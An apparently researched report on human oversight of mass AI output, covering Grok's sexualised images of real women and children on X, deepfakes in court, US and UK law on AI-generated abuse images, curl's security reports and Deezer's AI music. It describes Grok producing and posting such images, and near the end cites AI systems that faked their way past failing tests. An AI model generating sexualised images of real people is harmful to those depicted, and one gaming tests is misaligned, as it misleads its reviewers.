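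### Grok's images of women and children

In the first days of 2026, moderators faced a surge of images made by X's own chatbot, Grok. From late December, users asked it to alter photographs of real people by removing their clothes, dressing them in bikinis or putting them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account published more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

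Two teams estimated how many of the images Grok posted on X were sexual. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from that period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

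The sample is so large that chance can explain very little of the gap. The campaign group's estimate included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Both estimates also depend on how well the AI models classified the pictures.

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and it is often hard to tell whether a person in a picture is under 18. The group defined "sexualised" broadly, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, although The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* described them all that way. The total therefore isn't comparable with the IWF's counts.

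Moderators could tell that the pictures on Grok's account were AI-made, but it was harder to judge how old the person was and whether the picture was illegal. In many cases a real child was involved. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that one user had Grok turn a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Once someone saves such a picture and posts it elsewhere, the next moderator may not know where it came from.

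Reviewing 4.4 million images at ten seconds each would have taken about 170 moderators working eight hours a day for all nine days. A large company could afford that. But Grok published the images immediately, so moderators could only have shortened the time the images stayed online. Refusing the requests would have prevented the harm and left moderators with far less to review.

X took that route late and in stages. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, people could still generate sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. X was also slow to remove images. Of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample, 29% were still accessible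 on X on 15 January. Even after X deleted a post, the picture remained available at its direct web address.

Governments reacted within days, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to act against Grok. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months later, it had not reached even a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, partly because X fixed a separate fault that had let some users get past its age checks for pornography.

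Users of Grok's account made more than a million sexualised images in only nine days. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures may prevent a repeat.

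## What happens when a fake, or a claim of fakery, enters a case?

Police dispatchers and judges have to make decisions even when they can't tell whether a recording is genuine, whereas a fact-checker can just report the uncertainty. The dispatcher must decide whether to send a patrol car, and the judge must decide whether to admit the recording as evidence. A convincing fake can lead them to act on an event that never happened, or they may fail to act on a real one because someone falsely claims the evidence is fake. In American cases involving abuse images, the verdict may also depend on whether the child in the picture exists.

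### Hoax emergencies

In a prank that spread on TikTok in October 2025, people used AI to make pictures of a homeless man inside a home and sent them to friends or relatives as evidence of a break-in. Some recipients called the police. *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, covers cases in the US and Britain. A second entry, *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025), describes false alarms that police in China responded to.

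Police told the US television programme Good Morning America that they can't know at first whether such a call is real, so they have to treat it as if it might be. The police department in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that pranksters could face criminal charges for making false reports. The total police time spent on the prank is unclear.

A better detector would do little to prevent false intruder reports prompted by fake pictures, because the dispatcher hears a frightened caller and usually never sees the picture. But officers have an address to go to, and can soon establish that there is no intruder. An abuse image of an unknown child comes without an address, so mistaking a fake for a real image can take up a day or more of a specialist's time.

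### Fabricated evidence in court

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial and submitted videos, photographs and messages in support. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of the exhibits.

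Two of the nine were videos of a witness giving testimony. The judge compared them with a third video of the same witness that appeared genuine. The accent, pauses and gestures were quite different, and in the suspect videos the mouth movements didn't match the words. Another exhibit showed a man in colour against the black-and-white background of a doorbell camera picture.

Michael Berman, a legal commentator who quotes the ruling at length, highlights a different clue, the metadata of one video, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. One of the plaintiffs said the witness had supplied the video and that AI had been involved, but the judge pointed out that the phone was too old to run Apple's AI features. This argument is weak by itself, and much weaker than the comparison with the genuine video, because anyone can make a video with other software and the judge also suspected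 that someone had edited the metadata.

The judge questioned the plaintiffs at a hearing in June 2025, required them to answer further questions under oath, and dismissed the case permanently on 9 September. The judge found that two of the videos were deepfakes and remained suspicious of other exhibits, but did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. The judge reasoned that excluding only the proven fakes would not solve the problem because others might go undetected. In November the judge refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

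The fakes were fairly crude, and the court had a real video of the witness for comparison, but dealing with them still took about three months. By dismissing the whole case, the court avoided a forensic examination of every exhibit. Police who seize a mixture of real and AI-made abuse images can't set aside the whole collection because some of it is fake, since the children in the real images are no safer.

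Few judges report having dealt with deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed judges for a report released in March 2026, and 931 replied, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 had ever seen a litigant challenge a recording as a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Ten of those 15 had seen just one in 2024 and 2025.

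The survey counted challenges, so it would not include a fake that nobody questioned. In one of the few cases the center's researchers traced, a confidential informant in Texas gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the deception came out only at the informant's sentencing. Esquire Solutions doesn't say whether AI played any part. Ordinary editing could have done the same harm, but AI allows more people to produce such evidence.

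### The "deepfake defence"

As people better understand that AI can fake recordings, wrongdoers can more easily dismiss genuine ones as fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend, and lawyers call its use in court the deepfake defence.

So far, judges have generally rejected such claims when no other evidence supported them. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but it did not accept an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. Lee (2026) cites the case in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, an account of new guidance for judges. The guidance is not binding, and Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, describes it as an updated document for Canada's federally appointed judiciary. It advises judges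 to decide claims of fakery on the other evidence, without accepting them just because the technology exists or dismissing them out of hand.

American courts dealt with similar arguments before generative AI was widely available. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message. The defence had not connected it to the messages in the case, so the demonstration could only have made the jury distrust text messages in general.

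In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defendant won. A federal judge in New York overturned the result, but only after the plaintiff had gone through a whole trial.

Prosecutors can answer an unsupported claim of fakery most easily when they have plenty of other evidence. If police find an abuse photograph on the camera that took it, along with ordinary pictures of the same child in the same room, a defendant will struggle to persuade a jury that AI made it. Prosecutors have much less evidence to rebut the claim when police find only a downloaded copy showing a child nobody has identified, who is also the child who most needs police to keep looking.

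### Draft rules for US courts

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that wants a recording admitted needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Testimony from someone who recognises the voice or the scene may be enough.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a proposed addition to the rules for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Suppose a prosecutor offers a video and the defendant objects that AI made it. The defendant would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the video is a fabrication. If the defendant did so, the prosecutor would then have to convince the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the scene would ordinarily not be enough for this, since a good deepfake could fool the witness too.

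The first step protects courts from having to investigate every recording that someone calls a fake. Of the surveyed judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% would want some initial evidence before looking into one. But the requirement must not be too strict, because a defendant who can't afford a forensic expert may be telling the truth about a fake. Among the judges who described the evidence they would want, only 3% would require it to come from an expert. The most common answer, at 42%, was minimal evidence such as a sworn statement or a technical sign that something is wrong.

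The committee decided in May 2026 that the rule was not yet necessary because courts had seen so few cases, but it is keeping the draft ready in case that changes. This is reasonable on the present evidence. However, if many fakes began to appear in court, the draft would not take effect quickly because it would still need to go through public comment.

Another proposal shows how long that can take. Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers in court without an expert witness. Comments were open for six months, until February 2026. The committee then rewrote the rule but did not send it forward, and in June the body above the committee returned it for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer.

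Under the revised draft of Rule 707, police who want to use a detector's result as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the detector reached it. The judge would also consider whether anyone had tested the detector in conditions similar to the case. Few detectors could meet that standard for abuse imagery, because their developers mostly test them on other kinds of pictures. An expert who relies on the detector faces the same difficulty, because an existing rule already requires experts to use reliable methods.

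The committee planned to discuss both drafts with technology experts at its autumn meeting in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. At about the same time, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could become a serious problem for US courts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

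All these rules govern whether a jury may see a piece of evidence. A jury that sees an abuse image may still have to decide whether it shows a real child.

### Why US law asks whether the child exists

In most criminal cases, a defendant who claims that a picture is fake is challenging one piece of evidence, but in an American abuse imagery case, the claim can affect whether there was a crime at all. This is because of a series of Supreme Court rulings on the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

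In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it placed sexual images of children outside the First Amendment's protection, whether or not they are obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) therefore allowed states to punish people for possessing such images even at home. The Court explained that Ohio was trying to protect the victims by destroying the market for the images, rather than trying to control what people think.

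This reasoning requires a victim. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to computer-generated pictures that only appear to show a minor, but the Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It held that the government may not ban lawful images just because they look like unlawful ones. Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which covers obscene images of minors even if the minor does not exist. To be obscene, an image must appeal to sexual interest, be patently offensive by community standards and lack serious value.

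In England and Wales, the legal test is mainly how realistic a picture is. Mai and colleagues compare the two systems, and the table combines their account with the American rulings.

| What the picture shows | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Real abuse of a real child | Illegal to make, share or possess | Illegal to make, share or possess |
| An identifiable real child, in a picture altered to look sexual | Illegal under a separate provision that the 2002 case did not challenge | Illegal if realistic, as for a photograph |
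| No real child, realistic and obscene | Illegal to make or share; courts have begun to protect possession at home | Illegal, as for a photograph |
| No real child, realistic but not obscene | Protected under the 2002 ruling | Illegal if indecent |
| A cartoon or other unrealistic image | Illegal to make or share if obscene | Illegal if it meets the test for a "prohibited" image |

The fourth row is less settled than it looks. Mai and colleagues note that US federal law also covers possession of AI images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. But a conviction for a wholly synthetic image that was not obscene would be hard to reconcile with the 2002 ruling.

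### The Anderegg ruling

A court considered the limits of home possession in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. In October 2023, Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a minor what seemed to be AI-generated abuse images. The user explained in accompanying messages that he had made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Police traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. Prosecutors say he produced hundreds of images.

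Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16 and possessing them. They conceded that none of the images behind the charges showed an actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Anderegg still faces the other three charges. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) contains the full opinion.

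The government argued that synthetic images can help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal and support the market for real material. It also argued that as AI images improve, it becomes harder to prove that an image shows a real child, and that police would have to spend limited time "searching for children who do not exist". The court answered that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these justifications in 2002. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a ruling from before generative AI, but a lower court can't overrule the Supreme Court.

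Offenders continue to abuse children and share the images even though convincing computer-made substitutes now exist, and people with AI CSAM often have genuine material too. This weakens one part of the Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning. The Court doubted that virtual images supported the market for real ones, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a substitute were just as good.

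Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled a 2002 warning by Justice Clarence Thomas that technology might one day make the laws against real abuse images impossible to enforce, and wrote that, according to some experts, "that day may have arrived". They also raised an argument the government had not made, that demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones to train on, because researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators.

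The dataset is weak evidence for this, because developers who gather pictures from the whole web can include abuse images by accident. The IWF has better evidence. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 specialised AI models on one dark web forum, including some that offenders had deliberately trained on material from real abuse to reproduce identified victims.

To assess the burden on police, the two judges relied mainly on statements NCMEC made in March 2024, before realistic AI abuse videos became common. They acknowledged that the record contained too little evidence to settle such questions. A prosecutor who wants the Supreme Court to reconsider would have a stronger argument with measurements of how much time police lose.

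### What investigators have to prove

The ruling protects someone who keeps obscene synthetic images at home, but not someone who makes or shares them. Police in the Seventh Circuit who find realistic AI images on a home computer therefore have good reason to look for prompts, installed models and messages. Mai and colleagues point out that a watermark can also help, because it may show which model produced an image and so help police work out whether the suspect made the image or downloaded it.

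If a suspect has a large collection, prosecutors can often avoid arguing about doubtful images by basing the charges on files that show children police have already identified, since nobody can plausibly claim that those children don't exist. This is a sensible way to win a conviction, but it gives investigators an incentive to concentrate on known victims rather than on children nobody has found, whose pictures add least to the prosecution.

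The hardest case is one in which a suspect has only realistic pictures of unknown children and there is no sign that he made or shared them. If he claims they are synthetic, prosecutors in the Seventh Circuit may have to prove that at least one of the children is real. Identifying a child would settle the question and might also lead to a rescue, so the search serves both the prosecution and the child. If police can't identify any of the children, they may also be unable to charge him.

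In Britain, a suspect gains little by claiming that AI made a realistic image, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers such images as "pseudo-photographs". Gullon-Scott, a forensic well-being specialist, writes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (2026) that the constitutional background to the Anderegg ruling has no real counterpart in Britain. Officers still have to work out whether there is a child to rescue, but they can charge the suspect in the meantime.

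In Britain, it was already illegal to possess instructions for making abuse material, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 added an offence of making, possessing or distributing an AI image generator intended for that purpose. Police have to show what the tool was for, since the offence doesn't cover general-purpose generators that are merely capable of producing such images. The US has no equivalent federal offence, though a few states, such as Texas and Tennessee, have passed their own laws.

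Differences between national laws matter most when suspects live in several countries. If owning or sharing wholly synthetic abuse material is not a crime where a suspect lives, the local police may have no grounds to search his home, and would then miss any photographs of real children he keeps there. Operation Cumberland, a 19-country operation in February 2025, targeted an international group that shared such material. Police arrested only 25 of the 273 suspects, or 9%. Some arrests may have come later, so the low share doesn't prove that the legal gaps Europol complained of prevented more arrests.

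A revised EU directive on child sexual abuse could close some of these gaps. It would explicitly cover AI-generated material and make it a crime to create, possess or offer AI models designed to produce it. In early 2026, EU institutions were still negotiating its text and penalties, according to the IWF. The EU's existing ban on AI systems designed to generate CSAM doesn't cover the images people keep or share.

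## What does this suggest about human oversight when AI output outpaces review?

A detective, a content moderator and an engineer who checks AI-written code all face the same arithmetic. AI output grows with computing power, which a company can buy in months. Review grows with the number of trained people, who take longer to find and, in child protection, often leave. For any team:

share of items reviewed = (reviewers × hours per reviewer) / (items × hours per item)

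If the number of items rises tenfold, the team can employ ten times as many reviewers, spend a tenth of the time on each item, or have people review only a tenth of the items. Few organisations can afford that many reviewers, and rushing makes the reviews worse, so most effort goes into reducing how much people have to review.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether human review works. If one item in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who passes everything is right 99.99% of the time but misses the dangerous one.

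Child protection work suggests that automated screening can create a second queue, as Amazon's million false matches did, and that a label's usefulness depends on the sender's incentive to fill it in. It also suggests that reviewers should spend their time where they can change the outcome, and that making senders bear some of the burden may do more than hiring reviewers. A software project and a music service have published enough figures to test these ideas.

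### Security reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its maintainers check every report of a security flaw, and from 2019 they paid rewards for genuine ones, an arrangement called a bug bounty. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 81 genuine flaws and more than $90,000 in rewards by July 2025.

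By then, anyone could use AI to write a plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist. About 20% of that year's submissions were what Stenberg called "AI slop", and only about 5% of all submissions had described real vulnerabilities.

The project first tried requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, a rule Stenberg announced in a May 2025 post that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions, and the team would ban anyone who sent slop. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, though public shaming helped a little.

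Reporters who admitted using AI faced extra questions, which they could have avoided by lying without penalty, so the label was bound to fail. It would soon have become useless anyway. By April 2026, almost every report involved AI and most were good, so knowing that a reporter had used it would no longer have helped the team find the bad ones.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that slop was no longer a problem but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The weekly numbers of confirmed and unconfirmed reports below are estimates from the published rates.

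| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 2 | at least 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | about 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed per week | about 0.1 | about 1.1 |
| Not confirmed per week | about 1.9 | about 6 |

Better reports meant more work, because each confirmed flaw needs a patch, a search for when it first appeared and a published advisory. Reports that didn't describe a vulnerability also roughly tripled, though many of them described ordinary bugs. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, was working more than ever and spent almost all his days on the reports. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025.

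Stenberg, who posts as bagder, attributed the better reports to better tools, telling someone who asked what the project had changed: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. The number of reports also rose after curl ended its bounty, so rewards can't have been the main reason people sent them. Ending the bounty may have deterred some people from sending junk, but curl's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from that and how much came from better AI tools.

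In July 2026 the maintainers went further and refused all vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly their best project decision in a long while, but he expected a flood of reports when they reopened. The first week brought only seven, one of them a confirmed low-severity flaw, according to his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026). That is about a normal week's intake, so few people seem to have been holding reports back.

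Police can't close the CyberTipline for a month, and the pause was risky even for curl. In September a researcher reported one of the project's worst flaws in a long time. If the report had come in early July, it could have waited for weeks.

### When a scanner adds to the queue

In autumn 2026 curl joined a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans important free software for flaws. Stenberg describes the result in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the maintainers spent days checking them. They confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one came with advice that would have created the flaw it was meant to fix.

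The scanner was good at finding bugs but bad at triage. Of its 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, though only 11% belonged in the security queue, and a person had to work out which. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team needed several hours to reduce them to one.

Amazon's matches, nearly all worthless, and these reports, nearly all useful, both created a second queue because finding a possible problem had become much easier than checking it. The scanner's reports came with reproducers, programs that trigger the claimed flaw, so curl's maintainers can test a claim by running one, but police have no comparable test for a picture of an unknown child.

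The Amazon case is also the best argument for putting the burden on senders, since Amazon was a single, known company that could have checked its own matches first. Stenberg wrote of curl's reporters in 2025, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time," but they are mostly strangers with replaceable accounts.

Charging companies for each report could backfire in child protection, because they might hold back the single-image reports that look weak but occasionally lead police to a child. Requiring companies to check a match before reporting it is safer, because it removes false matches without giving them a reason to drop true ones. However, it means somebody at the company has to look at the images.

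### AI music at Deezer

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. In January 2025 it received 10,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). Deezer screens the tracks with software, labels those it identifies as AI-made and keeps them out of recommendations, but users can still play them.

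Deezer (2026) estimates that its detector misses two in every 1,000 AI tracks. Deezer's sales page *Detect AI music* gives a false positive rate below 0.01%. At these rates, if Deezer received 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks in a day, the detector would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly label fewer than nine human ones.

These are a vendor's own figures. An earlier study by Deezer researchers, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), reported 99.8% accuracy in a test but warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could still cause trouble.

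But Deezer can tolerate some error. A missed AI track only adds one more song to a very large catalogue. A musician whose work is wrongly labelled loses recommendations and perhaps income, but the label is public and Deezer can remove it. The harm from a wrong label will grow a little when Deezer lets users hide AI music from their searches, which it plans to do before the end of 2026.

The same detector would not be accurate enough to decide which abuse images to discard. If it worked as well on pictures and 1% of a queue were synthetic, about 1% of the files it flagged would be real. That is ten times the share at which a team could safely skip flagged files in the earlier example. Deezer's task is easier partly because so much of the music it receives is synthetic. With half the deliveries AI-made, only about one flagged track in 10,000 would be human-made.

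Deezer also tries to remove the financial incentive to upload AI tracks. It found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, and it excludes such streams from royalty payments. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, but uploads have risen ninefold since January 2025. Uploaders can send the same track to many services at once, so one service refusing to pay may do little to discourage them. Deezer's policy limits the damage from these uploads without stopping them, which is enough for Deezer because it doesn't need anyone to listen to each track.

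Human reviewers would add little to Deezer's screening. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% failed to tell two AI songs and one real one apart. Deezer can therefore save its staff for work where their judgement makes a difference, and curl does something similar by raising the bar for what counts as even a minor vulnerability. Both can do this because they have a fair idea of how bad a wrongly dismissed item could be, whereas a detective comparing two single-image reports does not. Spending time where it can change the outcome is sound advice, but a team needs some information before the review to follow it.

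### Using AI to help people judge AI

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. Many of the methods use AI to help the person. In one, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested simple versions of this. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was usually right but not always. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not their overall accuracy.

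In the second experiment, people read long answers from the model and researched them online. One group also received the model's advice on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

That result is a warning for any team that plans to solve its problem by adding review time, because people who start from a machine's verdict may spend the extra time finding reasons to agree with it. An analyst could write down a judgement of a picture before seeing the detector's score. Earlier research that Recchia and colleagues cite proposes delaying the machine's prediction in this way to counter confirmation bias.

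Some earlier experiments were more encouraging, and people and AI together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from one and concluded that people had probably done well by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. This works only while people know things the model doesn't. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, though, the team did better than both.

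Review by an IWF analyst who knows a victim's history is likely to add something, because no detector has that knowledge, but a tired reviewer who has only the picture may add very little. The experiments used a 2023 model and members of the public, so they don't show how well specialists would do. Today's models are far more capable, which probably means general reviewers can add even less.

Good AI systems are also hard to supervise because they rarely fail. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops about checking an AI system that grades student work. Participants were told that organisations use AI only where it performs very well, which makes the remaining errors hard to detect.

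Other researchers divide the work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer, by using experts who can at least rule something out. Suppose an AI system chooses one of ten diagnoses, and for each patient a specialist rules out one wrong diagnosis, picked at random from the nine. If the system is right, the specialist never contradicts it. If it is wrong, the specialist happens to rule out its answer one time in nine. So in this simple case:

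error rate = 9 × share of answers that a specialist rules out

If specialists rule out 2% of the system's answers, the system is wrong about 18% of the time. Calculating this error rate doesn't require knowing any of the correct diagnoses. But eight in nine of the wrong answers remain unidentified, so the patients who received them are no better off. The method is useful for deciding whether to trust a system, but much less useful for finding the one case that matters.

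*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a different approach, in which a second AI model watches a conversation between a person and an AI system that may be trying to mislead them. After each turn, the second model either sends the person a private warning or does nothing. Someone who heeds the warnings has less to work out alone, but has to judge how far to trust the second model.

### Who reads AI-written code?

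Like the detectives, AI developers are beginning to have trouble keeping up with the output of their own AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic has predicted that if its staff can't review code as fast as its AI model Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

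Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, while people were writing fewer review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Comments per line are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, and some discussion happens elsewhere. But together with engineers' accounts of their own habits, the decline is reasonable evidence that people are checking less.

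Much of the research on scalable oversight concerns AI output that is too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output is likely to overwhelm reviewers well before its difficulty does. The experience of hotlines and curl supports this argument, because an expert can judge most of the individual items they receive. Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

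One proposal is to test the people responsible for the code instead of the code itself. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. No company has adopted such a rule, so there are no results yet.

If staff don't understand 10% of their projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one of those projects. If they don't understand just one project in 1,000, the chance falls to 2%. Audits could therefore do what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want, which is to reveal a general decline in understanding, but they would probably miss an isolated failure. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing the most important work first.

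curl's everyday practice is less ambitious. AI tools review proposed changes alongside the maintainers, and Stenberg says they regularly catch problems people would have let through. The project has kept its human reviews, so it gains accuracy but little time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike police dealing with offenders, an AI developer controls the system producing the material. It can log everything the system does, label each output automatically, and slow the system down when reviewers fall behind.

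A company that can slow down may still choose not to, because it could fall behind competitors that don't wait for their reviewers. Its incentives are no better than those of a platform choosing whether to fill in NCMEC's form. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how often staff intervene, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

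Software mistakes are also often easier to undo. A company can rerun code, test it and withdraw a faulty version, but nobody can give a child back the months when police weren't looking. This advantage is smaller when the software helps build another AI system. Bodkin and colleagues point out that correcting a flaw in a trained model can require retraining it, and that the flaw may be impossible to detect.

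The developer's reviewers are worse off than the police in one respect. An offender can alter a picture but has no control over the police database or the analyst's notes, whereas an AI system may write a program, its tests and the summary that the reviewer reads. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on systems that left work incomplete or faked their way past failing tests. This is a problem even if the system does not intend to deceive, because a mistake in the code can reappear in the summary, and a reviewer who reads only the summary would approve both.

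Using a second AI model to check the first one's output helps only if the two make different mistakes. At curl, people working separately with AI now often submit detailed reports of the same flaws. This overlap suggests that similar tools may also miss the same flaws.
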